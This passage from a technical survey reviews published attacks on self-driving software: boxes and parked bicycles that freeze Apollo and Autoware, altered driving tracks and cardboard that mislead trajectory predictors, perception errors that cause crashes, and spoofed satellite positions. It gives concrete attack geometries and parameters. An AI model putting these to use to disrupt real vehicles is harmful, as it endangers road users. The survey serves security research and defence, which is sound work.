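PlanFuzz starts from a moment in a simulated drive and adds random objects. It keeps the layouts that come closest to breaking the invariant, varies them, and repeats. If a random change pushes a box into the lane, where stopping would be reasonable, PlanFuzz moves the box on to the far side of the road. This lets the search explore a new area without testing a layout that breaks the constraints.

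The planner's decision alone does not show which layouts came close, because it stays at "go" until it switches to "stop". PlanFuzz instead monitors the comparisons in the code that lead to a stop. If the planner stops when the free width falls below 2.11 m, a layout that leaves 2.2 m is closer than one that leaves 2.6 m. The distance measure is, in simplified form,

D = Σ sᵢrᵢ,

where sᵢ counts the steps in the code between comparison i and the stop decision, and rᵢ runs from 1 (far from the triggering value, or never reached) to 0 (triggered). Comparisons that influence the decision only indirectly get less weight.

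### How two boxes close an empty lane

Apollo 5.0 checks whether a lane is blocked in three steps:

1. It takes the full width of the lane as free space.
2. It adds a 0.4 m buffer to the near edge of each static object and removes any part of the lane that the buffer covers.
3. It treats the lane as blocked if less than 2.11 m remains, which is the default width of the car.

Boxes just outside both edges of a lane reduce its usable width by 0.8 m. The car needs 2.11 m, so the boxes block any lane narrower than 2.91 m. Wan and colleagues give 2.7 m as the minimum width of an urban lane, which leaves 1.9 m. If that is the road's only lane, the car stops permanently. A 3.5 m lane would stay open, as would a 2.7 m lane with a box on only one side. The boxes can be up to 5 m apart along the road because the program processes nearby objects together.

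Each rule is sensible on its own. The buffer allows for errors in measurement and steering, the width has to include the mirrors, and a car should not enter a gap that is too small. But a 2.11 m car centered in a 2.7 m lane has only 0.295 m on each side, so it cannot keep 0.4 m away from objects at both edges. The conflict does not arise on an empty road, because the program applies the buffer to objects, not to lane edges.

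Autoware uses different code with a similar flaw. It rejects any path that passes within 1.2 m of an object, so objects beside the road can make it treat a lane up to 4.35 m wide as blocked.

### Nine flaws

PlanFuzz found nine flaws, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware.

| Software | Manoeuvre | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Following a lane | Static objects outside both edges | Permanent stop |
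| Apollo | Changing lanes | A car following behind | No lane change, destination not reached |
| Apollo | Passing a stopped vehicle | Another object in front of that vehicle | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Passing a stopped vehicle | Static objects off the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Crossing at traffic lights | A pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Crossing at traffic lights | A pedestrian leaving the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
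| Apollo | Crossing at a stop sign | Parked bicycles off the road | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Static objects outside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Cars in neighbouring lanes | Emergency stop |

Eight of the nine flaws can keep the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently. The ninth causes an emergency stop. Wan and colleagues attribute all but one of the flaws to overcautious settings or logic. The exception, which involves static objects off the road while the car passes a stopped vehicle, is probably a coding error. The program doesn't reset its variables between objects, so it can treat two separate boxes as one wide obstruction to the car's view.

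The team also removed features from PlanFuzz to test whether it needed them, with ten 24-hour runs for each version and starting situation. The full tool took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw, compared with 208 seconds without the distance measure and 165 seconds without the step that enforces the constraints. A general-purpose fuzzer, which feeds a program many varied inputs, found none of the nine flaws. The comparison used only starting situations in which PlanFuzz had already succeeded, which probably favours the full tool.

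Three case studies tested the planner in a closed-loop simulator, running alongside perception and control software. In one, a car running Autoware stopped about 10 m before two boxes beside the road and had not moved after 30 minutes. The team confirmed from the code that the car would never move.

In another, Apollo waited at an otherwise empty four-way stop because of two parked bicycles. Apollo lets vehicles and bicycles that arrived earlier go first, and it counts any bicycle within 5 m of a lane, even one without a rider. A timeout lets the car proceed if only one vehicle or bicycle is left on the waiting list, so it never applies when there are two bicycles.

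The remaining case involved a lane change. Apollo treats the target lane as occupied if any part of a nearby vehicle is within 2.5 m of that lane's centre. Even a 3.6 m lane extends only 1.8 m from its centre, so a vehicle up to 0.7 m outside the lane still counts as occupying it. A car following close behind made Apollo stay in its lane and miss its route.

Wan and colleagues also manually drove a real car along a 3.5 m lane with a box and a bin beside it. Given the recorded lidar data, Autoware's planner output a stop decision in every frame. This shows that real sensor data can trigger the flaw, though the test was not closed-loop.

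### What later work found

All the Apollo flaws were still present in version 6.0, the latest when Wan and colleagues wrote. They report no response from the developers, and there seems to be no public account of a fix. Baidu has sought patents on more flexible buffers. *Lane Boundary and Vehicle Speed Based Nudge Decision* (Zhu, 2022) describes calculating the space for passing an obstacle from the lane and the car's speed and width. *Parallel obstacle buffer system for path planning* (Zhu, 2023) describes drawing several boundaries around obstacles, with buffers ranging from a minimum to a maximum. Baidu filed the second in May 2020, so it was not a response to the published attack. It is unclear whether Apollo uses either method.

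Apollo 7.0 could still get stuck in many ways. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 20,635 simulated tests on Apollo's planner and found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced to 15 causes. Five of these causes, covering 156 of the behaviours, involved only cars that failed to move. Each test added only one other vehicle, so the study did not repeat the two-box test.

One of the five concerned stop signs. Apollo stops the car by placing a virtual wall in front of it, and only Apollo's stop-sign mode can remove the wall. If the car recalculates its route after its front has crossed the line, Apollo switches to lane-following mode and the wall stays. This failure has little to do with caution, and neither do some failures in Autoware. *Txt2Sce* (2025), for example, describes a mismatch between two internal paths that puts Autoware in an endless loop, so the car never starts.

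Other studies made cars stop by misleading perception. In *Natural Adversaries*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) placed simulated bins, benches and trees according to Singapore's official guidelines and waste companies' advice. Apollo 7.0 broke 15 of 24 traffic laws, mostly by hesitating or failing to proceed. It mistook some bins for pedestrians and waited for them. But in one scenario the bins led it to read a red light as green, so the same kind of object can also make an unsafe situation look safe.

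*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports a closed-loop test on a real car running Autoware, with a safety driver on board. Mirrors created phantom obstacles in the lidar data, and the car stopped in every successful attack. The paper attributes the vulnerability to the sensor rather than the planner, which is fair because a planner should stop for an obstacle that appears to be directly ahead.

### When no path is safe enough

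Roboticists call the general difficulty the freezing robot problem. *Frozone* (2020) defines it for a robot in a crowd as the situation where the planner rejects every forward velocity because the gaps between pedestrians are too small for the robot to keep its minimum distance. According to *L2B* (2020), this happens once congestion passes a certain level, and the robot either stops or takes needless detours.

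For a worst-case planner, adding an object can rule out paths but should never make a rejected path acceptable, so an attacker can keep adding objects until the car's only option is to stand still. Objects that can move make this easier. Suppose a planner assumes that pedestrians can walk at 1.4 m/s in any direction. After three seconds, each pedestrian's reachable set has a radius of 4.2 m. Two people on opposite sides of an 8 m road can then block its full width, even if both are waiting for a bus.

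*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes this build-up of cautious predictions as one cause of freezing. It adds that even perfect predictions of each person's path would not prevent freezing if the planner does not model cooperation. In a dense crowd, a gap may open only because people make room for the robot.

Probability-based planners can also freeze. If a path passes ten pedestrians and each has an independent 0.2% chance of stepping into the car's way, the total risk is about 2%. A planner with a 1% limit rejects the path, even though it would accept the risk from any one pedestrian.

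### Worst-case planning or crude rules?

Wan and colleagues expect these flaws to be common because companies have strong reasons to avoid crashes. In a UC Irvine announcement, Wan said that designers are logically cautious, but that this caution can turn a car into "a traffic obstruction, or worse". On this view, planners are vulnerable because they guard against the worst case.

One could argue that the rules are just crude. Neither Apollo nor Autoware, as tested, is a worst-case planner in the strict sense, because neither checks a path against every situation in a stated uncertainty set. The buffers serve a similar purpose, but the bicycle rule determines who goes first, and a better rule would ignore bicycles without riders. PlanFuzz did not test a probability-based planner, so its results cannot show that one would do better.

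An example in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) supports the reply. A simulated car merged ahead of a vehicle that was 35 m from the merge point. When the researchers added another vehicle behind the first, at 45 m, the car waited for both to pass. Consistent worst-case reasoning would not produce this result, because if merging ahead of the nearer vehicle was safe, the farther one should have made no difference. Kim and colleagues also patched four of the 15 causes they had found, and the failures disappeared with no apparent side effects, which suggests that those stops had not made the car safer.

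The reply is weaker for the buffers. Suppose a probability-based planner limits the total risk of touching either of the two boxes in the 2.7 m lane to 1%, and errors in the clearance on each side are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is 0.1 m, the risk is about 0.3% and the car drives through. If it is 0.155 m, the planner needs a margin of 0.4 m on each side, the same as Apollo's buffer, and the car stops. Better sensors or rules would let the car through narrower lanes, but a narrow enough lane would still stop any planner that needs a margin.

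The two approaches differ more over the pedestrian standing by the crossing. A worst-case planner that assumes the pedestrian could step out has to wait as long as the person stands there. A probability-based planner can lower its estimate of that chance after a minute without movement and drive on. Crude rules explain many of the nine flaws, but a strict worst-case planner would still have this flaw unless its designer added a rule for when to stop assuming the worst.

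### What the fixes would cost

A patch is enough to fix the coding error, but Wan and colleagues consider the other eight flaws harder to fix because safety may require the existing settings. Apollo's buffer would have to shrink from 0.4 m to 0.295 m to let the car through the 2.7 m lane. With the standard deviation of 0.155 m from the example above, this would raise the risk of touching a box from 1% to nearly 6%.

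Wan and colleagues suggest adjusting the buffer to the car's speed instead, much as Zhu's 2022 application does. Ignoring reaction time, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 8.3 m to stop from 10 m/s but only 0.33 m from 2 m/s. Creeping past the boxes would therefore take some extra time but reduce safety much less than passing them at speed. An attacker could still slow traffic and force the car to pass with its smallest permitted margin. Wan and colleagues also propose detecting suspicious arrangements of objects, though the car would still need a safe way to respond to one.

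Another option is an escape procedure for cars that have been stationary too long. Apollo's documentation describes one that finds a new route, but Kim and colleagues found that the code lacked it when a stopped vehicle blocked the car near a junction. Such a procedure can leave every buffer unchanged, but the car needs somewhere else to go, which a single-lane road may not offer. Remote operators can help, but not always, as stalled robotaxis on real roads show. Remedies for crowds, such as having the robot ask people to move, as in *L2B*, are of limited use with objects like boxes.

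None of these planner changes corrects false perception. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), camouflage on a vehicle shifted its apparent position by 0.42 m, 0.77 m and then 1.16 m over three frames. The vehicle seemed to drift towards the self-driving car's path, and the car abandoned overtaking. A smaller buffer might have let the car continue, but would have left less room if the drift had been real.

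Developers also can't assume that software that sometimes stops needlessly can safely be made less cautious. Autoware.Universe, the successor to the version that Wan and colleagues tested, passed only 6 of 14 scenarios in a simulated driving test described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Among other failures, it did not respond properly to vehicles cutting in, and it braked for a person crossing the road only when the car was already very close.

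## Driving patterns that mislead motion prediction

A planner relies on a predictor to estimate how other road users are likely to move, and most current research predictors are neural networks trained on recorded traffic. Small changes in a vehicle's recent track can sometimes cause large changes in its predicted path, so an attacker can mislead a planner with a track that is only slightly unusual.

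### From a recent track to several futures

The predictor receives a vehicle's recent positions, usually with speeds and headings, along with the tracks of its neighbours and often an image of the road map. On nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving, researchers usually give the predictor four positions, half a second apart, and have it predict the vehicle's motion over the next six seconds.

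A single predicted path works badly at a junction, where the average of "left" and "right" may run straight into a wall. Trajectron++, a 2020 model that many attack studies use, therefore calculates several futures with probabilities. In simplified form,

p(Y | X) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(Y | X),

where X is the observed data and Y the future track. Each k is a type of movement, such as keeping to the lane or changing lanes. The weight wₖ is its probability, and pₖ describes the likely paths if the vehicle moves that way. The weights add up to 1. Because both the paths and the weights depend on X, an altered track can change either.

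A simple planner plans around the most likely of these futures and ignores the rest. A chance-constrained planner adds up the probabilities of all futures in which its plan would lead to a collision, though it may drop futures whose probability is below a cut-off to save computation.

### How a shifted weight removes a constraint

Suppose a self-driving car is catching up with a car in the next lane. The predictor gives an 88% chance that the other car stays in its lane, 10% that it cuts in, and 2% that it does something else. The planner plans for every outcome with a probability of at least 5%, so the self-driving car stays back to leave room for the cut-in.

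If an altered track lowers the predicted probability of a cut-in to 4%, the planner drops that constraint and pulls alongside, even if the other car's position and speed are correct to the centimetre. Networks commonly compute a score for each future and weight it in proportion to the exponential of that score, so lowering the cut-in's score by only about 1 reduces its probability from 10% to 4%.

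A planner without a cut-off can make the same mistake. If one cut-in in five would cause a collision, lowering the weight on a cut-in from 10% to 4% reduces the estimated risk from 2% to 0.8%, which is below a 1% limit. Raising the weight from 4% to 10% pushes the risk above that limit, and the car brakes for a cut-in that no driver intends.

### A lane change that never happens

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, studied an attacker who drives near the victim along a computed track. A search program starts with a normal track and adjusts it to maximise the prediction error. The program can move each position by at most a set distance, 1 m by default, and must keep speed, acceleration and changes in acceleration within three standard deviations of the dataset's average.

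In single predictions across three predictors and three datasets, the attacks raised the average error by 167%, and 62% of them shifted the predicted path by more than half a lane. On one dataset, the share fell from 54% to 22% when a track had to mislead every prediction for three seconds. The lower figure is more relevant to driving because a car keeps updating its plan. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, criticises research on prediction attacks for showing success in isolated frames without analysing whether the effect lasts.

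In a case study by Zhang and colleagues, a car drove straight ahead beside the victim, on a track altered by at most 0.5 m over three seconds. The average sideways error of the car's predicted path grew from 0.18 m to 1.27 m, so the predicted path crossed the victim's. Under Apollo's planning logic, the victim tried to stop before the crossing point, which required braking at 12 m/s². That exceeds both the software's limit and what most cars can achieve on a dry road, so a real car would presumably brake as hard as it could. They also reproduced the attack on Apollo 6.0 in a simulator.

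They then retrained the predictor with randomly altered tracks and smoothed its input. The sideways error fell to 0.91 m and the braking to 6 m/s², which is still hard. On average, this defence reduced the error under attack by 26% but raised the error in normal traffic by 11%. They rejected adversarial training, which means training on tracks that an attack has computed, because it takes a lot of computation and is too specific to particular attack goals.

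### Tracks that a real car can follow

A real car probably could not drive some of these tracks. Moving one recorded position by x, while its neighbours stay fixed, changes the implied acceleration at that point by 2x/Δt², where Δt is the time between samples. A 0.5 m shift implies 4 m/s² if the samples are half a second apart, but 100 m/s² if they are a tenth of a second apart. Limits taken from a dataset do not necessarily prevent unrealistic accelerations. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) point out in *AdvDO* that the highest acceleration in nuScenes is over 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can manage.

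AdvDO alters the car's acceleration and steering instead of its positions, then calculates the track with a model of vehicle motion so that it stays physically drivable. When Cao and colleagues gave the older search realistic limits, it raised the average error of AgentFormer, another widely studied predictor, only from 1.83 m to 1.88 m. AdvDO raised it to 3.39 m.

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, made a similar comparison at ten samples a second. The older attack raised Trajectron++'s average error from 0.115 m to 3.07 m, but its tracks required average accelerations of more than 30 m/s². Drivable tracks raised the error to 1.03 m, or to only 0.25 m if the car also had to remain able to complete its intended manoeuvre. Much of the increase in error in the earlier results may therefore come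 from tracks that no car could drive.

Drivable tracks can still cause collisions, as Cao and colleagues showed in simulation with a rule-based planner and one using model predictive control (MPC).

| Planner | Plan updates | Collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | None for 6 seconds | 26 of 150 | Not applicable |
| MPC | None for 6 seconds | 10 of 150 | 43 of 150 |
| Rule-based | Every half second | 12 of 150 | Not applicable |
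| MPC | Every half second | 7 of 150 | 23 of 150 |

The rule-based planner always keeps to the middle of its lane, so it never left the road, but it couldn't swerve to avoid anything. In one case the victim car hit another car side-on, and in another it stopped for no reason and a following car ran into it. The other vehicles followed recorded tracks and could not react, so real traffic might avoid some of these collisions.

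### A collision course that looks safe

The closest published case to the ignored cut-in also comes from Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues. They used 1,024 recorded left turns from a driving simulator, in which a human driver crossed the path of an oncoming self-driving car. The predictor made its forecast when the oncoming car could only just stop before the junction. The attack searched for a track that would hit the self-driving car while the prediction stayed close to normal.

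About 72% of the drivable tracks were on a collision course, but only about 2% of the predicted futures contained a collision, compared with 1.5% without an attack. A planner with a 5% cut-off would usually have ignored the danger, with 1.2 seconds or less left before impact.

The attacker's largest shift to the observed track averaged only 5 to 7 cm, and most of the hostile movement came after the prediction. A predictor trained on normal traffic estimates what normal drivers do next, so a driver who intends to crash can mislead it by behaving normally until it makes its prediction. More accurate predictions of normal driving would not solve this.

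### The latest position and speed

Other attacks need no special driving. Gibson, Babazadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars*, altered each input of Trajectron++ and AgentFormer in turn and measured the increase in prediction error. The models were sensitive almost entirely to the most recent position and velocity. The changes were very large (half of each input's range, or 40 m for position), so the ranking of the inputs is more informative than the size of the errors.

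The ranking follows from how the models work. Trajectron++ predicts a vehicle's future actions, then calculates its path from the current position and velocity. If that velocity is wrong by 2 m/s, the path will be about 12 m off after six seconds even if the network predicts the actions perfectly. AgentFormer predicts positions relative to the current one, so an error in the current position shifts the whole path. A simple formula that assumes constant speed would have the same weakness.

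Gibson and colleagues also altered the map image. In one scene, this raised Trajectron++'s error for the vehicle ahead from 1.97 m to 26.52 m. The predicted positions bunched together, and the planner brought the following car from 17.6 m/s to a stop. But the attack changed each image value by 20 units on a scale with a range of 1, and the planner had no limit on braking, so its plan stopped the car instantly. Setting the latest velocity of the car ahead to zero had the same effect, because that car then appeared to be stationary.

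A change of 0.025 units, too small to notice, raised the error from 1.34 m to 4.79 m for Trajectron++ and from 0.10 m to 1.04 m for AgentFormer. Gibson and colleagues do not report that a change this small caused a stop. They found that altering the map often made Trajectron++ switch between types of movement, much more often than altering the track did. The map may therefore be the better target for an attacker who wants to shift the weights.

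### A parked car that seems to pull out

Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, misled the predictor Trajectron++ with pieces of cardboard near a parked car. The cardboard changed the shape that the victim's lidar recorded, so the detector placed the parked car up to about a metre from its true position, and sometimes facing the wrong way. Because of this error, Trajectron++ predicted that the parked car would move out into the road.

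The team drove a test car past the parked car at 5 and 10 km/h. In 18 of 20 trials, the planned path changed by more than a metre, typically because the new plan included sudden braking. Randomly placed cardboard never had this effect. The driving software processed the recorded data afterwards, so the test did not show how braking would have changed the later frames. When the team moved the cardboard by 0.3 m, the attack worked in only one of five trials.

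Lou and colleagues report a "collision rate" of up to 63% in tests on 100 recorded scenes. This is the share of cases in which the parked car's predicted path crossed the victim's planned path, not the share that ended in a crash.

### Newer predictors and planners

Most of these results concern Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, which date from 2020 and 2021. In *STEP*, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) tested newer predictors on recordings from German roundabouts, using attacks that altered acceleration and steering. They measured error as the average distance between the true path and the best of six predicted paths.

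| Predictor | Without attack | Tracks altered by up to 0.25 m | Tracks altered by up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 1.7 m | 1.8 m | 2.3 m |
| Wayformer | 1.4 m | 10.2 m | 10.2 m |
| AutoBot | 1.6 m | 14.5 m | 14.5 m |

Newer designs are therefore not reliably safer, though ADAPT held up well. Accuracy in normal traffic is a poor predictor of robustness to attack, since Wayformer was the most accurate of the three without an attack. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also found that models with similarly small errors on normal data differed in their sensitivity to attack.

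Wayformer's error was about 10 m even when the attack had targeted a different predictor. Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues conclude that an attacker may not need access to the victim's model. That is plausible, but the error also hardly depended on the size of the alteration, so the models may be failing because of something all the altered tracks share, such as the smoothing that is part of the attack, rather than because of changes chosen to deceive them.

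Much of the research assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the model, according to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025). *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its attacker can see only whether each altered track fools the predictor. The attack starts with a track that does, then moves it closer to the original for as long as it still fools the predictor. With changes below 0.45 m, it faked a manoeuvre in 76% to 81% of cases when the predictor had no map, and in 41% when it had one. The tests used two older models, Trajectron++ and GRIP++.

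End-to-end systems may have no separate predictor, but other drivers can still mislead them. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a search for drivable manoeuvres that cause a planner to fail. The search uses a fast imitation of the planner that reacts as the hostile car moves. The most effective manoeuvres differed between the two planners in the study. *Off the Rails* (2026) targets the part of an end-to-end planner that scores the car's own possible paths. Its mathematical analysis suggests the attack tends to make the planner switch to a different, dangerous path instead of gradually bending the current one. This is similar to the shifted weight in the cut-in example, except that the scores here belong to the victim's own paths.

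Hostile traffic had a smaller effect in *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), which used a learned model to control the surrounding vehicles in closed-loop tests. The average score fell from 70.24 to 67.46, and every planner did worse, whether rule-based, optimisation-based or learned.

### Real vehicles and false data

Zhang, Cao and both Schumann teams model an attacker who has a real car close to the victim and forges no data. The attacker must compute a track in advance, guess what the surrounding traffic will do, and follow the track to within a fraction of a metre, probably under software control. Lou's attacker doesn't have to drive during the attack, but must be able to place objects at the right spot and, in the main version, know the victim's software.

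Gibson's attacker only needs to falsify data. V2V messages are well suited to this because CAMs and BSMs report a vehicle's current position and speed, the inputs that most influence both predictors. Small shifts injected through shared perception could have a similar effect. Falsifying the map image would usually require access to the car's software or the source of its maps.

A false message can also describe a track that no car could drive, which makes the older attacks usable again. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues expect simple filters to catch such tracks by their extreme accelerations. An AdvDO track would pass these filters even if the sender never drove it, because AdvDO keeps acceleration and steering within a vehicle's limits.

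### How much training helps

Adversarial training has had mixed results. Cao and colleagues report that training on AdvDO's tracks made a predictor 54% more robust. Training on tracks from the older search helped much less, probably because many of them were unrealistic. Lou and colleagues found a smaller benefit against their cardboard attack. With this training, predicted and planned paths crossed in 35% of cases instead of 40%, but the predictor became slightly less accurate on normal scenes.

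A simple physical check did better. A car's heading can change only as fast as its speed and steering allow, so a parked car cannot turn around between two frames. When Lou and colleagues replaced impossible headings with calculated ones, the rate fell from 40% to 25%, but the check detected fewer than half of the attacked scenes.

There is also a limit to how far a predictor should learn to ignore small movements, because a real lane change often begins with a drift of half a metre. A predictor that disregards such drifts will recognise real cut-ins later. The detector that Zhang and colleagues tested has a related problem. It flagged tracks with unusually variable acceleration, which caught 88% of the altered tracks but also 27% of the normal ones.

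### Planning without the probabilities

A worst-case planner can ignore the predictor and use reachable sets. It then leaves room for a cut-in whether the predicted probability is 10% or 4%. The fake lane change in Zhang's case study would not cause extra braking, because the planner would already have allowed for a real one.

The planner is still vulnerable to false positions and speeds, because it calculates the reachable sets from them. If the cardboard makes a parked car seem to move between frames, even a planner that assumes stationary cars will stay parked would have to treat that car as moving.

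Worst-case planning is most restrictive when cars travel side by side. In 3.5 m lanes, two centred cars that are each 1.9 m wide have 1.6 m between them. A car accelerating sideways at 2 m/s² can close that gap in about 1.3 seconds. A planner that must guarantee safety for longer than that could not drive beside another car or meet oncoming traffic on an ordinary two-lane road. Stopping would not always help, because an oncoming car could still swerve into a stationary one.

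Designers therefore have to shrink the reachable sets, for example by assuming that drivers stay in their lanes or by learning limits on other drivers' behaviour. An attacker with a real car can deliberately violate such an assumption. In the left-turn study, a planner that allowed for every physically possible turn could have braked in time, but it would also have braked for honest drivers waiting to turn.

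A compromise is to plan for every predicted future, regardless of its weight. This would prevent the mistake in the cut-in example only if the cut-in is among the predicted futures. In the roundabout tests, even the best of Wayformer's six predicted paths was off by about 10 m on average.

Reachable sets restrict the planner much less when applied to the vehicle ahead. If both cars travel at 20 m/s and can brake equally hard, a planner with a half-second reaction time needs a gap of only 10 m to allow for the hardest possible braking. A planner could therefore ignore the predicted probabilities for the car in front without having to leave a large gap, and still rely on them for cars in neighbouring lanes.

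## Errors small enough to pass as normal noise

A detector that does well in tests can still cause a crash, because test scores average over hundreds of detections and a crash may depend on a handful of them. An attacker may therefore be able to cause a crash with errors that look no worse than a good detector's usual mistakes. Researchers have looked for such errors in the reported positions of other vehicles and in a car's estimate of its own position.

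### Shrinking an error that causes a crash

Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, ran their search in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They measured the quality of the planner's input with the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines how reliably a detector finds objects with its errors in their position, size, heading and speed. Perfect data scores 1. They also used a variant,

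NDS-t = ½ [NDS + (1 − L)],

where L is the longest unbroken gap in the detection of any vehicle, as a fraction of that vehicle's track. The variant penalises long gaps because a tracker can usually bridge short ones.

The search has two stages:

1. The program hides one vehicle at a time from the planner for a whole drive. If the car crashes, the program shortens the gap until it finds roughly the shortest one that still causes a crash.
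2. The program restores some of the missing detections, with small random errors in position and heading. It keeps a change only if the score rises and the car still crashes.

The search would not work if it started with small errors, because the planner handles nearly all of them and the search would have no failure to improve on.

The team tested two planners. One finds a trajectory by optimisation. The other follows its lane and sets its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula for following other cars.

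| Planner | Scenario | Missed detections after stage 1 | After stage 2 | Mean position error | NDS-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | Overtaking a stopped vehicle, with oncoming traffic | 63 | 2 | 0.21 m | 0.97 |
| Optimisation | Left turn across traffic | 48 | 1 | 0.12 m | 0.97 |
| Optimisation | Right turn | 70 | 6 | 0.14 m | 0.98 |
| IDM | Following a vehicle at constant speed | 172 | 63 | 0.55 m | 0.88 |
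| IDM | Following a vehicle that overtakes another | 69 | 35 | 0.05 m | 0.98 |

In the left turn, a single missed detection and 383 slightly inaccurate ones were enough. Most of the NDS-t scores were higher than any score that BEVFusion, a strong camera-and-lidar detector, achieved on the nuScenes validation recordings. This comparison may make the errors look milder than they are, because the simulated scenes contain only a few cars, while city recordings include many distant or half-hidden ones.

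The errors were concentrated in moments when the car was close to the vehicle it hit, so the averages in the table understate them. In some cases, successive errors moved a vehicle's apparent position step by step, which misled the tracker.

### Why random testing misses these failures

Before the search, Sadeghi and colleagues had made the system robust to ordinary errors. They trained a statistical model to reproduce BEVFusion's errors, then adjusted the system until 100 random samples in each scenario caused no collisions. Zero failures in 100 samples shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3%.

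More samples might not have helped much, because the failures are isolated. When the team randomly added or removed detections and shifted positions in the failing inputs, the share that still caused a crash fell quickly, while the quality scores fell more slowly. Each failure therefore has nearby inputs of similar quality that the planner handles safely.

The statistical model nevertheless rated the failing inputs as highly typical, mostly around the 95th to 99th percentile of real detector output. To see how an input can be both typical and rare, write F for the set of errors e that cause a crash and p(e) for their probability density. The chance of a crash is

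P(crash) = ∫_F p(e) de,

which depends on the size of F as well as on how typical each error in it is. Sadeghi and colleagues note that nobody can compute this integral in practice, so they cannot show that the total risk is either acceptable or too high.

Suppose a crash requires ten independent position errors in a row, each in a particular tenth of its normal range. Each error is ordinary, but the chance of all ten is one in ten billion. A fleet that met this situation a million times a day would crash about once in 27 years. An attacker who could set the errors could cause the crash on the first attempt. A low average failure rate, though good evidence that a planner handles random noise, is therefore weak evidence that it can withstand an attack.

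The two kinds of planner also treat isolated failures differently, because a chance constraint permits them if they are rare enough and a worst-case planner does not. To cover the cases in the table, though, the worst-case planner's uncertainty set would have to include missed detections as well as position errors. The planner could cover short gaps in detection by remembering lost vehicles for longer, but it would hardly be able to drive if it had to assume that any vehicle might be missing from its data.

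### Could an attacker produce them on the road?

The isolation of harmful inputs among harmless ones arguably also protects the car. The search for harmful inputs replayed the same drive many times, with the other vehicles following fixed paths. A real attacker gets one attempt in changing traffic and must place errors of the right size in the right frames of a moving car's data. A small mistake would probably produce a harmless input instead. *SoK* lists similar obstacles for radar spoofing, where some attacks need precise control of the signal's angle and others need an uninterrupted series of false signals.

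The reply is convincing for the refined errors but weaker for the gross ones from stage 1, which only require a vehicle to disappear for long enough. An attacker who can write false values directly into the data also avoids the problem of aiming at a sensor. Attackers have little need for a high NDS anyway, because it would not hide an attack from onboard checks. Calculating the score requires the true positions of all vehicles, which a car on the road doesn't have. The refined errors matter more to developers, who might approve a detector because it scored well.

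### Keeping the errors realistic

Sadeghi's statistical model treated each vehicle separately and never invented one. Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024), in *EMPERROR*, built a neural network that imitates a detector's errors across a whole scene, including false objects, duplicates and mistakes that affect several vehicles together. The network turns a set of hidden variables z into a list of detections. The search looks for values that bring the planned path close to another road user, subject to

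|z − μ| ≤ κσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each variable in that scene. A smaller κ keeps the errors closer to typical ones.

The team tested a planner trained on recorded human driving. With typical errors imitating those of the BEVFormer detector, its planned path led to a collision in 3.36% of nuScenes scenes. The search raised this to 4.47% with κ = 1, 5.27% with κ = 2 and 6.20% with κ = 3. The paper's headline increase of 85% is the relative rise from 3.36% to 6.20%, which means collisions in fewer than 3 additional scenes per 100. Results for two other detectors were similar, at 5.88% and 6.28% with κ = 3.

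The successful errors were no larger overall than those of a real detector. They mostly affected speed, for example by making the planner accelerate or brake suddenly in stationary traffic. Each variable was limited to three standard deviations, but the combination could still be unlikely because many variables could be unusual at once. The test was also open-loop. It compared three-second plans with recorded traffic, so neither the car nor anyone else could react. The planner was also far from roadworthy, since it collided in over 3% of scenes even without an attack.

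### How a car weighs evidence about its own position

A car that misjudges its own position can leave its lane even if it detects every other vehicle correctly. If it wrongly places itself a metre to the right of the lane's centre, it steers a metre to the left.

Most research systems estimate position with a Kalman filter. In Apollo, inertial sensors update the estimate 200 times a second by measuring acceleration and rotation. Five times a second, the software matches lidar data to a stored map to obtain a position, and once a second a satellite position arrives. In one dimension, the filter combines its current estimate x with a new measurement z by

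x_new = x + K(z − x), with K = P/(P + R).

The less certain the filter is of its current estimate, the more it moves towards a new measurement. A common safeguard treats a measurement z as an outlier if (z − x)²/(P + R) exceeds 3.84, where x is the current estimate, P is its variance and R is the variance reported for the measurement.

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.1 m for the satellite position and 0.05 m for the current estimate. The Kalman gain K is then 0.2, so a false shift of 0.2 m moves the estimate by 0.04 m, and the filter treats anything more than 0.22 m away as an outlier. If the estimate's standard deviation rises to 0.2 m, the same false shift moves it by 0.16 m, and the outlier limit doubles. A less certain estimate therefore gives a false measurement more weight and makes it harder to reject.

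### How false satellite positions take over

Accurate lidar positions normally pull the estimate back before the next satellite position arrives. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) measured how well this works in Apollo by searching for the most harmful sequence of ten false satellite positions. In 76% of the ten-second windows in a real recording, even the most harmful sequence could not shift the estimate by 0.9 m, the distance needed to leave a local road. In artificial data without sensor noise, no shift exceeded 8 cm.

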